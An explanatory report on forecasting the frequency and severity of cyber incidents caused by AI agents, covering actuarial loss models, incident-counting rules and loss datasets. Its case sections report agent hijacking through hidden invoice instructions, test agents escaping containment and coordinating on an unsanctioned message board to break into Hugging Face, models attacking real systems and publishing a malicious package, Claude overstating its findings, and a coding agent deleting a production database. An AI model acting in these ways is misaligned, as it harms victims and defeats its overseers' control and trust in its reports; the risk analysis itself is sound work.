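# Forecasting the frequency and severity of cyber incidents caused by AI agents

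## What is being forecast, and the basic model of cyber losses

Forecasting cyber incidents means estimating how many incidents a given group of organisations will have in a given period and how much money they will cost. Insurers use these forecasts to set premiums and to decide how much capital to hold against a bad year. Companies use them to decide how much to spend on security, and governments use them to judge whether one failure could hurt a whole economy. The methods come from actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance. Actuaries applied them to storms and car crashes long before they applied them to cyber incidents.

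An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, describes such a system as one or more generative AI models joined to "scaffolding", the surrounding software through which a model can use tools. For example, a system that is told to "clear the support queue" and then resets passwords, closes tickets and emails customers by itself is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to reset a password is not.

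The harm an AI agent can do depends on both its model and how organisations deploy it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action space, the actions its tools allow, from its autonomy, which depends on how people configure the system. The same model might have read-only access to a calendar at one company and administrator rights over the payroll at another. Forecasters therefore need to consider where and how a model is deployed rather than give it a single risk figure.

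### Three routes to an incident

A cyber incident is agent-caused if an agent's actions were a necessary part of how the harm came about. This can happen in three ways.

An attacker may use an agent. Suppose a criminal group gives an agent a list of 400 dental practices and tells it to find a way into any of them. The agent scans their systems, finds a practice with an old flaw in its remote-access software, gets in and encrypts the patient records. The practice may never have used AI.

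An attacker may instead take over the victim's own agent. For example, a wholesaler might use an agent to read suppliers' invoices and schedule payments. A thief could send an invoice with hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details, and the next payment meant for that supplier, $80,000, would go to the thief. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that plant malicious instructions in data an agent is likely to take in.

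An incident can also happen without an attacker. For example, a haulage company asks its agent to free up storage space. The agent mistakes the live order database for an unused copy and deletes it, and the company's lorries stand idle for two days.

The January 2026 NIST notice uses much the same categories. It asked for evidence on attacks against agents and on uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens data or systems, but left out the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. A forecaster needs to cover all three routes and treat them separately, because each grows with different factors.

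### Frequency, severity and exposure

Frequency is the expected number of incidents a year in a stated population, and severity is the money lost in one incident. The insurer Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) uses similar measures, defining frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim.

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much activity produced it. Actuaries call that activity exposure and measure it in whatever unit fits the risk. If 1,000 firms suffer 60 incidents over three years, the exposure is 3,000 firm-years and the base rate, the past frequency per unit of exposure, is 2 incidents per 100 firm-years. For attackers who use agents, firm-years are a suitable unit because any connected firm can be a victim. For hijacked agents and agents that do damage unprompted, a better unit is the number of deployed agents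 or the hours they run, because a firm without agents faces these risks only through its suppliers.

The number of incidents can rise while the rate per unit of use falls, so the choice of unit can reverse the apparent trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report by insurers, AI researchers and others, compared an index of incidents involving advanced AI with an index of its use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. On these figures, an insurer would wrongly conclude that the technology was becoming more dangerous if it tracked only the count, and would wrongly expect its claims to fall if it tracked only the rate. The indices cover many kinds of misuse and harmful output besides cyber incidents, and the report cautions that the data are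 too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

### The compound model

Frequency and severity come together in what actuaries call the compound, or frequency-severity, model. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, describe it as standard across all lines of insurance. Let N be the number of incidents in a year and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the loss in each. The total loss for the year is

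S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

Both the number of terms and their sizes are random. In the basic version every loss comes from the same distribution, the losses are independent of one another, and the number of incidents is independent of their size. The expected total is then a simple product:

E[S] = E[N] × E[X].

Twenty incidents a year at an average of $50,000 give an expected loss of $1 million.

Multiplying average frequency by average severity can understate expected losses when the two rise together. Awiszus and colleagues cite evidence that they do in hacking breaches, and suggest, plausibly, that a well-protected firm should suffer fewer and milder attacks. Suppose half of a group of firms have 1 incident per 100 firm-years, costing $50,000, and the other half have 3, costing $150,000 each. Averaging across firms gives 2 incidents per 100 firm-years and $100,000 per incident, or an expected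 loss of $2,000 per firm per year. The true figure is $2,500, because the firms with more incidents also have costlier ones. The usual remedy is to split the portfolio into groups of similar firms and model each kind of incident separately within each group, though every split leaves less data per group.

The same assumptions give a formula for the variance, the standard measure of how widely the yearly total swings around its average:

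Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × (E[X])².

Most of the difficulty in forecasting cyber losses comes from the two variances in this formula. Var(X) is large when a few incidents cost far more than the rest, and Var(N) is large when incidents arrive in clusters. Neither variance by itself changes the expected loss, so a portfolio can have a reassuring average loss and still be capable of ruining its insurer.

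### Why an average is not enough

Textbooks often define risk as the probability of a loss times its magnitude. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) begins with that definition and then lists its faults, including that it reduces a complicated range of outcomes to a single event of fixed size that either happens or doesn't. For example, an insurer that pays out $10 million every year has the same average loss as one that pays $1 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. The first can pay its claims out of premiums, but the second needs to have $1 billion available at all times.

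An exceedance curve keeps the information that the average throws away. For each amount of money, it gives the probability that losses in a year will exceed that amount. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, build one from four imaginary years:

| Year | Losses | Total for the year | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
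| 3 | 500 and 300 | 800 | 500 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average yearly total is 250, which is not close to the total in any of the four years. The total exceeds 0 in three of the four years, so the curve starts at 75%. It exceeds 100 in only one year, so the curve is at 25% at that point. No year's total exceeds 800, so the curve ends there. A second curve, drawn from the largest single loss in each year, ends at 500. An insurer that used the second curve to set its reserves would be 300 short in year 3.

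Real models do the same with far more simulated years, typically 10,000 or 50,000, according to Wilkins in *Do Actuaries Dream of Cyber Cats?*, a guide from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. In the guide, the average yearly loss helps to set premiums, and the curve for single events helps to price reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. The curve for yearly totals helps to set capital, often at the level that yearly losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding.

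The 1-in-100-year loss is the amount that losses exceed with 1% probability in any one year. With 10,000 simulated years, a forecaster sorts the annual totals and takes roughly the hundredth largest. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that a 100-year flood has the same 1% chance each year, whatever happened the year before. If cyber risk were also constant, the chance of at least one year with such a loss in a decade would be nearly 10%. But cyber risk changes over a decade, so a 1-in-100-year cyber loss is best read as an estimate for the coming year only.

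### Heavy tails and independence

A loss distribution has a heavy tail when a few very large losses make up much of the total. For example, in one year, ten thousand of an insurer's clients might each lose about $20,000, for a total of about $200 million, while one other client loses $250 million, more than all the others combined.

*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, illustrates heavy tails by contrasting wealth with height. Most men's heights lie within ten inches of the average, while fortunes differ by orders of magnitude. The book defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of a larger loss eventually falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution, where each further million dollars cuts that chance by the same proportion. Extreme losses therefore stay possible far beyond the usual range.

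Cyber losses are heavy-tailed. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) examined 858 malicious data breaches with a recorded loss. The median loss was $0.5 million and the mean was $22 million, 44 times as much. An older collection of 994 cyber events, which Böhme and colleagues discuss, had a median of $1.9 million, a mean of $40.5 million and a largest loss of $13.3 billion. That one event accounted for about a third of all the money lost, and without it the mean drops to about $27 million. An average that depends so much on one event is a poor guide to next year's losses, and a short record with no giant loss will usually understate the risk. Researchers disagree about how heavy the tail is. The study behind the 994 events found it lighter than that of companies' other operational losses.

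Two incidents are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. When thousands of firms face independent risks, good and bad luck largely cancel out, which makes insurance affordable. Böhme and colleagues show how this changes when risks are linked, using an example of 200 risks that each have a 20% chance of costing $1 million. The expected total is $40 million, and if the risks are independent, the total falls between about $29 million and $51 million in 19 years out of 20. If part of each risk depends on a shared event, such as the discovery of a flaw in software that everyone uses, the expected total is still $40 million. But at the strongest link they consider, a loss of $100 million becomes a realistic possibility.

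Links between losses are normal in cyber risk. An insurer can limit its earthquake risk by spreading policies across continents, but Awiszus and colleagues point out that dependent cyber risks have no simple geographical boundary. AI agents add more links because many of them run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can become a common shock that affects many agents at once.

### A long record and a short one

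Forecasters have a substantial record of ordinary cyber losses. The database that Shevchenko and colleagues used holds 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, although only 4,667 of them, about 3.5%, include a loss amount. No comparable record exists for incidents caused by AI agents. Incidents that go undetected can't be counted, and as late as January 2026, NIST was still asking the public what methods could detect security incidents in an agent system after it is deployed.

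Waiting for a longer record will not solve this by itself. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone has doubled in about four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold during a one-year insurance policy. By the time there are enough claims to fit a model, the agents that caused them are out of date. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies the compound model to harms from AI and raises a deeper objection. The model needs a distribution of losses, which requires some idea of what could go wrong. People tend to infer future risks only from past ones, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem, and the worst agent-caused losses may have no precedent.

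The practical answer is to start from the long record and adjust it. There is a good case for this. A break-in by an agent ends in the same stolen data and halted production as a break-in by a person, and even damage without an attacker has forerunners in the database's categories for configuration and processing errors. The case against is that agents also fail in new ways. Trout and colleagues note that employees fall for phishing too, but that nobody updates and deploys all employees' minds at once. The ordinary record is therefore a better guide to what an incident costs one firm than to how many firms it will strike together. The forecaster's work runs in this order:

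1. Decide which incidents count as agent-caused, and gather the known ones.
2. Choose a record of ordinary cyber losses and correct its biases.
3. Estimate how often incidents happen per unit of exposure.
4. Fit a distribution to their size, with most care for the largest.
5. Adjust frequency and severity for attackers who use agents.
6. Add the incidents that arise from agents organisations run themselves.
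7. Model the common shocks that cause losses at many organisations at once.
8. Write scenarios for catastrophes without precedent, and combine all the parts into one exceedance curve.
9. Test the forecast against events and revise it.

To illustrate these steps, suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms for one year, an exposure of 10,000 firm-years. Attackers can use agents against any of the firms, but only some of the firms run agents of their own. The insurer wants to estimate the expected number of agent-caused incidents, their average cost, and its 1-in-100-year loss. The portfolio is hypothetical and its inputs are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so the results don't describe a real market.

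## Deciding which incidents count, and the record so far

The insurer in the example can't estimate how many agent-caused incidents its 10,000 firms will have until it decides what counts as one. Two analysts who read the same files can reach totals that differ tenfold if one counts every mishap and the other counts only costly ones. A written rule prevents this if the insurer sets it before looking at the cases. If the insurer waits until afterward, it can easily adjust the definition, perhaps without noticing, until the totals look right.

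### Writing the rule

The rule starts with the causal test, which requires that the agent's actions were necessary to the harm. To apply it, an analyst considers whether the other events would have led to the same harm without those actions.

A break-in counts if the agent did the work, even if the criminals could have done the same work by hand. That possibility matters for uplift, which is the change in an attack's frequency, success or damage due to the attacker's use of AI. The forecaster estimates uplift at a later step. The agent also doesn't have to be the only cause of an incident. It hardly ever is, because a weak password or an overly generous permission usually contributes too.

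The causal test also excludes many incidents that people loosely call AI crime. If a clerk sends money to a thief after a video call with a deepfaked executive, the loss belongs in the ordinary fraud figures, because AI produced the fake but no AI agent took any action.

Near misses, meaning attempts and errors that harmed nobody, go on a separate list. They can give early warning of losses, but adding them to the main count would inflate frequency and lower average severity. If an agent damages only the sealed-off environment where its developer is testing it, that is a near miss. If it gets out and breaks into a real company, the incident counts, but it is labeled as a test accident. The label is needed because the exposure for such accidents is the number of test runs at AI laboratories, which has little to do with how many agents ordinary businesses use.

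The rule also needs a minimum loss. If 90 incidents cost $2,000 each and 10 cost $200,000 each, a count with no minimum has 100 incidents with an average loss of $21,800. A count with a minimum of $10,000 has 10 incidents with an average loss of $200,000, and leaves out 90% of the incidents but only 8% of the total loss. Either count is acceptable as long as frequency and severity use the same minimum. For the portfolio of 10,000 firms, we assume a minimum loss of $10,000, with the cost of investigation and repair counted as part of the loss. Incidents with no published loss stay in the record, marked "unknown".

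Finally, the rule must set where one incident ends and the next begins. One workable approach is to count all the harm one organisation suffers from one cause as an incident, and all the incidents that share that cause as an event. The cause might be an attacker's campaign, a software flaw or a faulty setting. If attackers use one flaw to get into 30 insured firms, the insurer records 30 incidents and one event. It needs the number of incidents to estimate frequency and the number of events to model common shocks.

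### The rule applied to known cases

In September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a spying operation by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. The agent was a necessary part of the break-ins, so under the rule this counts as one event, a handful of incidents and around 25 near misses. Anthropic published no loss figures, and stolen secrets are hard to value even for their owners. The number of successes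 comes from Anthropic's investigators, not from Claude, which often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so it would miss a similar campaign that used another company's.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents they were, reported access to internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI later found that its agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Under the rule, this is a test accident with a real victim. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. *As AI Agents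 Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) lists system recovery and forensic investigation among the costs that cyber policies cover, so an insurer would probably have recorded a loss well above $10,000. However, neither company published a cost, and the same article states that this and similar escapes caused no reported damage.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and in September Anthropic added a fourth that its first search had missed. In each case, Anthropic had told a model that it had no internet access, but a faulty setting left it connected, and the model broke into real systems. One model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Another published a malicious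 software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The four incidents comprise seven runs, because four runs attacked the same company. The rule counts those four runs as one incident, with one victim and one cause. The other 14 systems that installed the package are probably near misses, because Anthropic believes that security vendors ran all 15 to scan new packages, according to Hinton's *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (2026). That leaves at least four incidents, all test accidents, but only one event if the same faulty setting caused them all. No losses are public. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, so these incidents might never have been recorded if Anthropic had not looked for them.

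In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. No attacker or test was involved, so this is an ordinary working accident. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* partly blames the cloud provider, whose system let the same command wipe the backups. The incident still counts, because the deletion would not have happened without the agent. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the company eventually recovered the data, so the first reports probably overstated the harm. None of these accounts gives a dollar figure for the loss. Any car rental business that lost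 more than $10,000 during the outage would count as a further incident in the same event.

### One incident or 700?

The Hugging Face break-in counts as one incident under the rule, because one organisation suffered the harm and the agents worked together to cause it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the break-in for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Counting by agent would therefore give about 700 attacks, and counting by action would give 17,600, most of which failed, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction (Fortune, 2026).

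Counting agents would leave the expected loss unchanged but ruin the rest of the forecast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a break-in like this costs $7 million and happens once every ten years on average. The expected loss is $700,000 a year. An analyst who counts agents would record 700 incidents of $10,000 each, or 70 a year on average, which also comes to $700,000. The difference appears in the variance formula. If incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate, the variance of their number equals its mean, and the two versions give:

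- one incident of $7 million: 0.1 × ($7 million)², a standard deviation of about $2.2 million;
- 700 incidents of $10,000: 70 × ($10,000)², a standard deviation of about $84,000.

The second version wrongly treats 700 coordinated agents as 700 independent accidents, so a $7 million year looks practically impossible, although the risk is the same.

Counts of agents are also unstable. The attack seemed to involve only one or two agents until METR published its findings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An insurer that counted agents would have had to raise its July figure several hundredfold in August, although the damage had not changed. The number of agents is still worth recording as a feature of the incident, like wind speed in a storm record. If each of the 700 agents had broken into a different company,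 the break-ins would count as 700 incidents in one event under the rule.

It is harder to say when the event began. OpenAI traces its agents' misuse of an internal software repository back to May. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage in that system. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, and from 8 July agents used a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. It seems better to count two events, because OpenAI had closed the first route and the agents needed a new one. One could also count a single long event, since it all took place in the same company's research systems and the agents used similar methods throughout. The choice can make a large difference to an insurance payout if the contract caps the payment per event.

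Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using a much finer unit, a single task that an agent carries out for a particular customer, with a log of every action. They argue that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow, so an insurer learns little from knowing only which model a customer uses. This unit suits agents that insured firms run themselves, because an insurer can ask for the logs, but an insurer will rarely see the logs of criminals' agents. Counting tasks also measures exposure better than harm, since most tasks end without any loss.

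### What the published counts measure

A few well-documented cases can't supply a base rate, so a forecaster naturally turns to organisations that count more widely. They count different things.

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that its editors compile largely from press reports. They give each of Anthropic's incidents its own number, which is close to what the counting rule requires. *Incident 1628* (2026), the entry for the malicious package, has 16 reports attached, so anyone who counted articles would count that incident 16 times. The editors dated it 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it, because Anthropic had not said when it happened. They used the same date for the other two incidents in that disclosure, so a monthly chart would show a cluster of AI break-ins in July only because Anthropic disclosed them then.

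The database's treatment of repeats is a bigger problem for estimating frequency. When a new incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the editors file it as a "variant" of the first instead of listing it separately. That makes sense for a catalogue of the ways AI can fail, but it can hide how often each failure happens. If the same coding agent deleted databases at 50 companies in the same way, the catalogue could list a single incident.

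The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that draws on news coverage. For each entry, an AI writes a summary and explains why the event is an "incident", in which harm has occurred, or a "hazard", in which harm plausibly could occur. The PocketOS entry describes one accident at one company. Another entry, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, describes a general trend and names no victim, but is also labelled an "AI incident". The number of entries is therefore a better measure of news coverage than of how many organisations were harmed.

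Surveys can capture incidents that never make the news. RSA, a security company, sponsored a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders in nine countries in September and October 2026. Hinton (2026), in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents*, reports that 40.7% said an AI agent had led to a security incident at their organisation. RSA's chief executive, Greg Nelson, acknowledged the figure's limits. The survey left respondents to decide for themselves what an agent was and what counted as an incident, so a "yes" could refer to someone's misuse of an ordinary chatbot. It also did not limit how far back the incidents could date.

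The 40.7% figure has no time limit, which alone makes it unusable as a yearly frequency. Assuming all the organisations faced the same constant risk, it would imply about 52 incidents per 100 firm-years if the answers covered one year, but about 17 if they covered three. Every respondent also worked at an organisation with at least 2,500 employees, so the figure is hard to apply to an insurer that covers mostly smaller firms.

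Comparisons within the survey are more useful because the same loose wording applied to everyone. Among organisations with fewer than 100 agents, 19% reported an incident, compared with 65% of those with more than 10,000. This fits the idea that more agents mean more incidents, although large users may differ in other ways. Detection probably matters too. Among leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every agent, 49% reported an incident, against 17% of the least confident. RSA suggests that the confident firms may have invested after an incident, or that their confidence may be misplaced. Firms that watch their agents closely may also notice more of what goes wrong.

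The survey provides little evidence about the severity of agent incidents, because respondents gave one total loss for all their incidents and did not report how much of it, if any, agents caused. Among organisations that had suffered an identity-related incident, 26% of those that had also had an agent incident reported losses above $10 million, compared with 8% of the rest. After adjusting for the number of agents, the gap narrows to about 21% against 9%. Organisations with an agent incident also reported far more attempted frauds, which Nelson took as a sign that they report more incidents of every kind.

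IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, 56% more than the year before, and that these cost $6 million on average. The study covers only organisations that had suffered a breach, 602 of them between March 2025 and February 2026, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a firm will have an AI-enabled breach. Most of the AI-enabled attacks were deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware, and the deepfakes at least would usually fail the causal test for agents. IBM compares the $6 million with an average of $4.99 million for all breaches, including accidental ones, so part of the difference may reflect the difference between malicious and accidental breaches.

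The IBM and RSA figures measure different things. If the portfolio's 10,000 firms suffered 200 malicious breaches in a year, a number chosen only for this comparison, IBM's share would make 50 of them AI-enabled. RSA's percentage would mean that 4,070 of the firms had had an agent incident at some point. The first result counts breaches in a year, while the second counts firms over an unlimited period, and the kinds of AI they cover overlap only in part. Averaging or multiplying them would be meaningless. Converting one into the other would require information that neither source provides: how many of IBM's AI-enabled breaches involved agents, how often comparable firms are breached, and what RSA's respondents had in mind when they answered.

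### Losses filed under other names

Insurance claims have so far revealed little about AI, though they should be a better record because each one includes a victim, a date and an amount. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that AI ranks second in the insurer Allianz's annual survey of business risks but isn't in the top 20 in its claims data. Allianz attributes the gap to how claims are labelled. Most AI losses are recorded under cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability, which covers managers who are sued over their decisions, and most insurers can't yet track AI's part in a claim. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". His judgement is informed, but Allianz has not measured the hidden losses, and some of the gap may exist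 because businesses' fears about AI exceed their losses from it so far.

Allianz sorts AI losses into four types, and only some of them would pass the counting rule:

- Direct losses, in which an AI system's own error does the harm, include cases like the PocketOS deletion. They also include a truck crash blamed on a driver-assistance system, which isn't a cyber incident.
- AI-related losses are mostly legal, such as suits by investors who say a company exaggerated its use of AI. None of these count.
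- AI-accelerated losses count when an agent carried out the attack. The £20 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake video call in 2024 does not.
- AI-dependency losses arise when a firm relies on AI that becomes unavailable. Allianz handled one at a large retailer, whose warehouses had to switch to paper after an outage that AI had not caused. These don't count either, because no agent's action led to the harm.

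An insurer that searched its files for "AI" would therefore find many claims that don't belong in the forecast and miss break-ins in which nobody realised an agent was involved. Totals based on news reports don't solve this problem. Allianz cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology count that rose from 179 AI incidents in 2023 to 453 in 2025, but the count covers AI incidents in general and isn't tied to an insured population.

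Hidden labels also make it easy to count the same money twice. Some agent-caused losses are already in the ordinary cyber record, under headings such as ransomware or system failure. A forecaster who starts from that record and adds a full allowance for agents will include those losses in both parts. To prevent this, an insurer can add a few fields to its claim form: whether an agent acted, who ran it, which model it used and which event the claim belongs to. For older claims, staff could reread a random sample and estimate the share that would have qualified. Until insurers do this, a forecaster can use the existing sources only for limited purposes:

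| Source | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face | That an incident happened, what the agents did and what they reached | A base rate, or the cost in money |
| METR's investigation by Wijk and colleagues | How many agents took part and how they worked together | The full extent of the damage, which was outside its scope |
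| AI Incident Database | A list of distinct kinds of failure, with links to reports | How often the same failure recurs, or reliable dates |
| OECD monitor | Leads to cases, and a picture of what the press covers | A count of separate incidents or victims |
| RSA's survey, as reported by Hinton | Comparisons between large organisations with few and many agents | A yearly frequency, or the cost of an agent incident |
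| IBM | The share of malicious breaches at breached organisations that involved AI of some kind | The chance that a firm suffers a breach, or the share due to agents |
| Allianz's claims review, as reported by Hinton | Evidence that existing claim labels hide AI's role | The number or total cost of the hidden claims |

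## Choosing cyber loss data and correcting its biases

The insurer can't get a base rate from the counts of AI incidents, so it has to start from ordinary cyber losses, which it can take from public loss records, insurance claims or surveys. The choice of source matters because the median loss ranges from tens of thousands of dollars in some to millions in others.

### What gets into each kind of data

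The largest public loss record belongs to Zywave, which took it over from Advisen. It holds more than 150,000 incidents, gathered from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and other public documents. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) compared it with two others and found only 5,714 usable financial losses in Advisen's data, with a median of $130,000. SAS OpRisk, a commercial database of operational losses, includes only losses above $100,000, and its 2,659 cyber events had a median of $1.64 million. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit, lists data breaches without their cost. The VERIS Community Database, a free collection of publicly reported incidents, is more useful for studying causes than costs.

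Claims data include many small losses that never reach the news, and insurers know how many policies the claims came from. Some insurers, such as Chubb and Coalition, publish results from their own customers. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policyholders. Others pool their claims through NetDiligence, a cyber-risk company, or CyberAcuView, an organisation that large insurers founded. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses 69,683 of CyberAcuView's US claims for incidents from January 2019 to October 2025.

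Surveys can reach uninsured firms that have disclosed nothing. But Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) warn in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* that a few very large answers can dominate the results. If one respondent in a survey of 1,000 firms types $1 billion instead of $1 million, the average loss rises by about $1 million.

| Data | What gets in | What stays out | What "loss" means |
|---|---|---|---|
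| Zywave (formerly Advisen) | Incidents that reach public documents | Undisclosed incidents, and most loss amounts | Mostly direct costs, such as incident response, lost revenue and settlements |
| SAS OpRisk | Publicly reported losses above $100,000 | All smaller losses | The publicly reported amount |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | US data breaches | Fraud and outages without a breach | The number of records exposed |
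| Verizon | Insured incidents that cost more than the deductible | Uninsured firms and uninsured costs | The insured loss plus the deductible |
| Surveys | Incidents that respondents know about and report | Firms that don't answer, and undetected incidents | The respondent's own estimate |

### The public record from 2008 to 2024

The most detailed recent analysis of Zywave's data is the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsored. Its trends, with losses in 2024 dollars, point steeply upward:

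| Measure | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents added to the public record each quarter | about 450 | about 3,000 |
| Modelled chance that a firm has at least one incident in a year | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Median loss | $190,000 | $2.9 million |
| Loss that one incident in ten exceeds | $6.0 million | $28.5 million |

The 9.3% is too high for an ordinary portfolio because it covers only firms already in the incident database. The Cyentia Institute used only those firms because nobody knows how many firms exist worldwide. It counted each firm's incidents in rolling 12-month windows and fitted a model to the counts. It calls the result an upper bound, and defends it on the grounds that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one before. Suppose 100,000 firms exist, 20,000 are in the database, and 1,860 of those have an incident this year. The yearly probability is then 9.3% among firms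 in the database but 1.86% among all firms.

The $2.9 million median also needs care because it is the end point of a fitted trend. The losses recorded for 2024 had a median of $950,000, and those from 2015 to 2024 had a median of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million. The trend also differs by incident type. The median ransomware loss rose from about $156,000 to $3.2 million, while the median for accidental disclosures and insider misuse fell from about $150,000 to $6,900. The study suggests that new disclosure laws added many minor leaks to the record, so part of that fall may reflect better reporting.

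Eling and colleagues used an earlier version of the same database and found that losses had recently shifted towards smaller amounts. They too suspected that stricter rules had revealed more small losses. Since two careful analyses of one database differ on whether severity is rising or falling, a forecaster shouldn't extend either trend into next year without supporting evidence from insurance claims.

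### How a median of millions fits an average of $116,000

Coalition recorded 1.54 claims per 100 policies in 2025, with an average loss of $116,000, according to its 2026 Cyber Claims Report. The Cyentia Institute's latest median loss is about 25 times that average.

Both figures can be right, because the cost of an expensive incident is much more likely to become public. Suppose 10,000 incidents happen in a year, of which 9,900 cost $60,000 each and 100 cost $5 million each. The average is $109,400. If the cost becomes public in 50 of the small cases and 60 of the large ones, the public record holds 110 losses with a median of $5 million, although 99% of victims lost $60,000.

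Firm size explains part of the gap. In Verizon's claims, the median loss was about $38,000 for firms with revenue below $25 million, $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million, and $283,000 for larger ones. The Cyentia Institute's median for firms with revenue below $100 million was $357,000, well above the medians for both of Verizon's smaller groups. So even among fairly small firms, costly incidents seem to be overrepresented in the public record.

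Claims studies also differ from one another. Verizon's median loss across all firms was $83,000, but its average was above $1 million. The researchers withheld the exact average because they considered it a poor guide to a typical loss. Coalition's lower average may reflect smaller customers, or a year with few very large claims. Averages also depend on whether a study includes claims that cost the insurer nothing. Verizon's analysis leaves them out and uses the 38,181 claims with recorded losses. Spreading the same total over all 69,683 claims would cut the average by 45%.

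Coalition's figures are the better starting point for the portfolio of 10,000 firms because the number of policies behind them is known. The example assumes that the firms resemble Coalition's policyholders and that every claim passes the $10,000 minimum. The insurer would then expect 154 ordinary cyber incidents a year with an average loss of $116,000, or about $17.9 million in total. This baseline already includes any agent-caused incidents among Coalition's 2025 claims. It gives only the average loss, so the insurer needs other data to estimate the largest losses.

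### Correcting for delay

The latest months in a public record usually appear to have few incidents, because many haven't been added yet. Eling and colleagues found that in Advisen's data, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and its discovery, and another 836 days passed before Advisen's staff entered it in the database. The medians were much shorter, at 33 and 538 days, because some delays lasted years.

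The correction works backwards through the two stages, adjusting first for discovered incidents not yet in the database and then for incidents not yet discovered. Suppose it is December, and the database lists 40 incidents that happened in June, all discovered in September. If only 20% of September's discoveries have reached the database so far, the true number discovered is about 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200. If victims have so far discovered 80% of June's incidents, the number that happened is about 200 ÷ 0.8 = 250, roughly six times the raw count.

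The full model estimates the percentages and the monthly totals together, since a low count can mean either few incidents or a long delay. It also lets the delays change over time. The corrected number of incidents rises steadily up to April 2021, whereas the raw count dips in the last few years. The rise is weaker in the SAS data after the same correction.

However, past delays may not apply to new data. Advisen began collecting data in 2007 but created most of its entries later, especially between 2016 and 2018, so its average delay partly reflects a backlog. A forecaster who applied that average to a database that adds incidents faster would overcorrect.

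The Cyentia Institute tried a simpler check. It added more than 3,500 incidents from Feedly, a service that tracks reports of attacks, to the count for the last quarter of 2024, and the apparent drop in that quarter disappeared. But the Feedly incidents with a known cost had a median loss of $28.5 million, because news outlets tend to cover the most damaging attacks. Feedly can therefore help count recent incidents, but it would badly distort estimates of severity.

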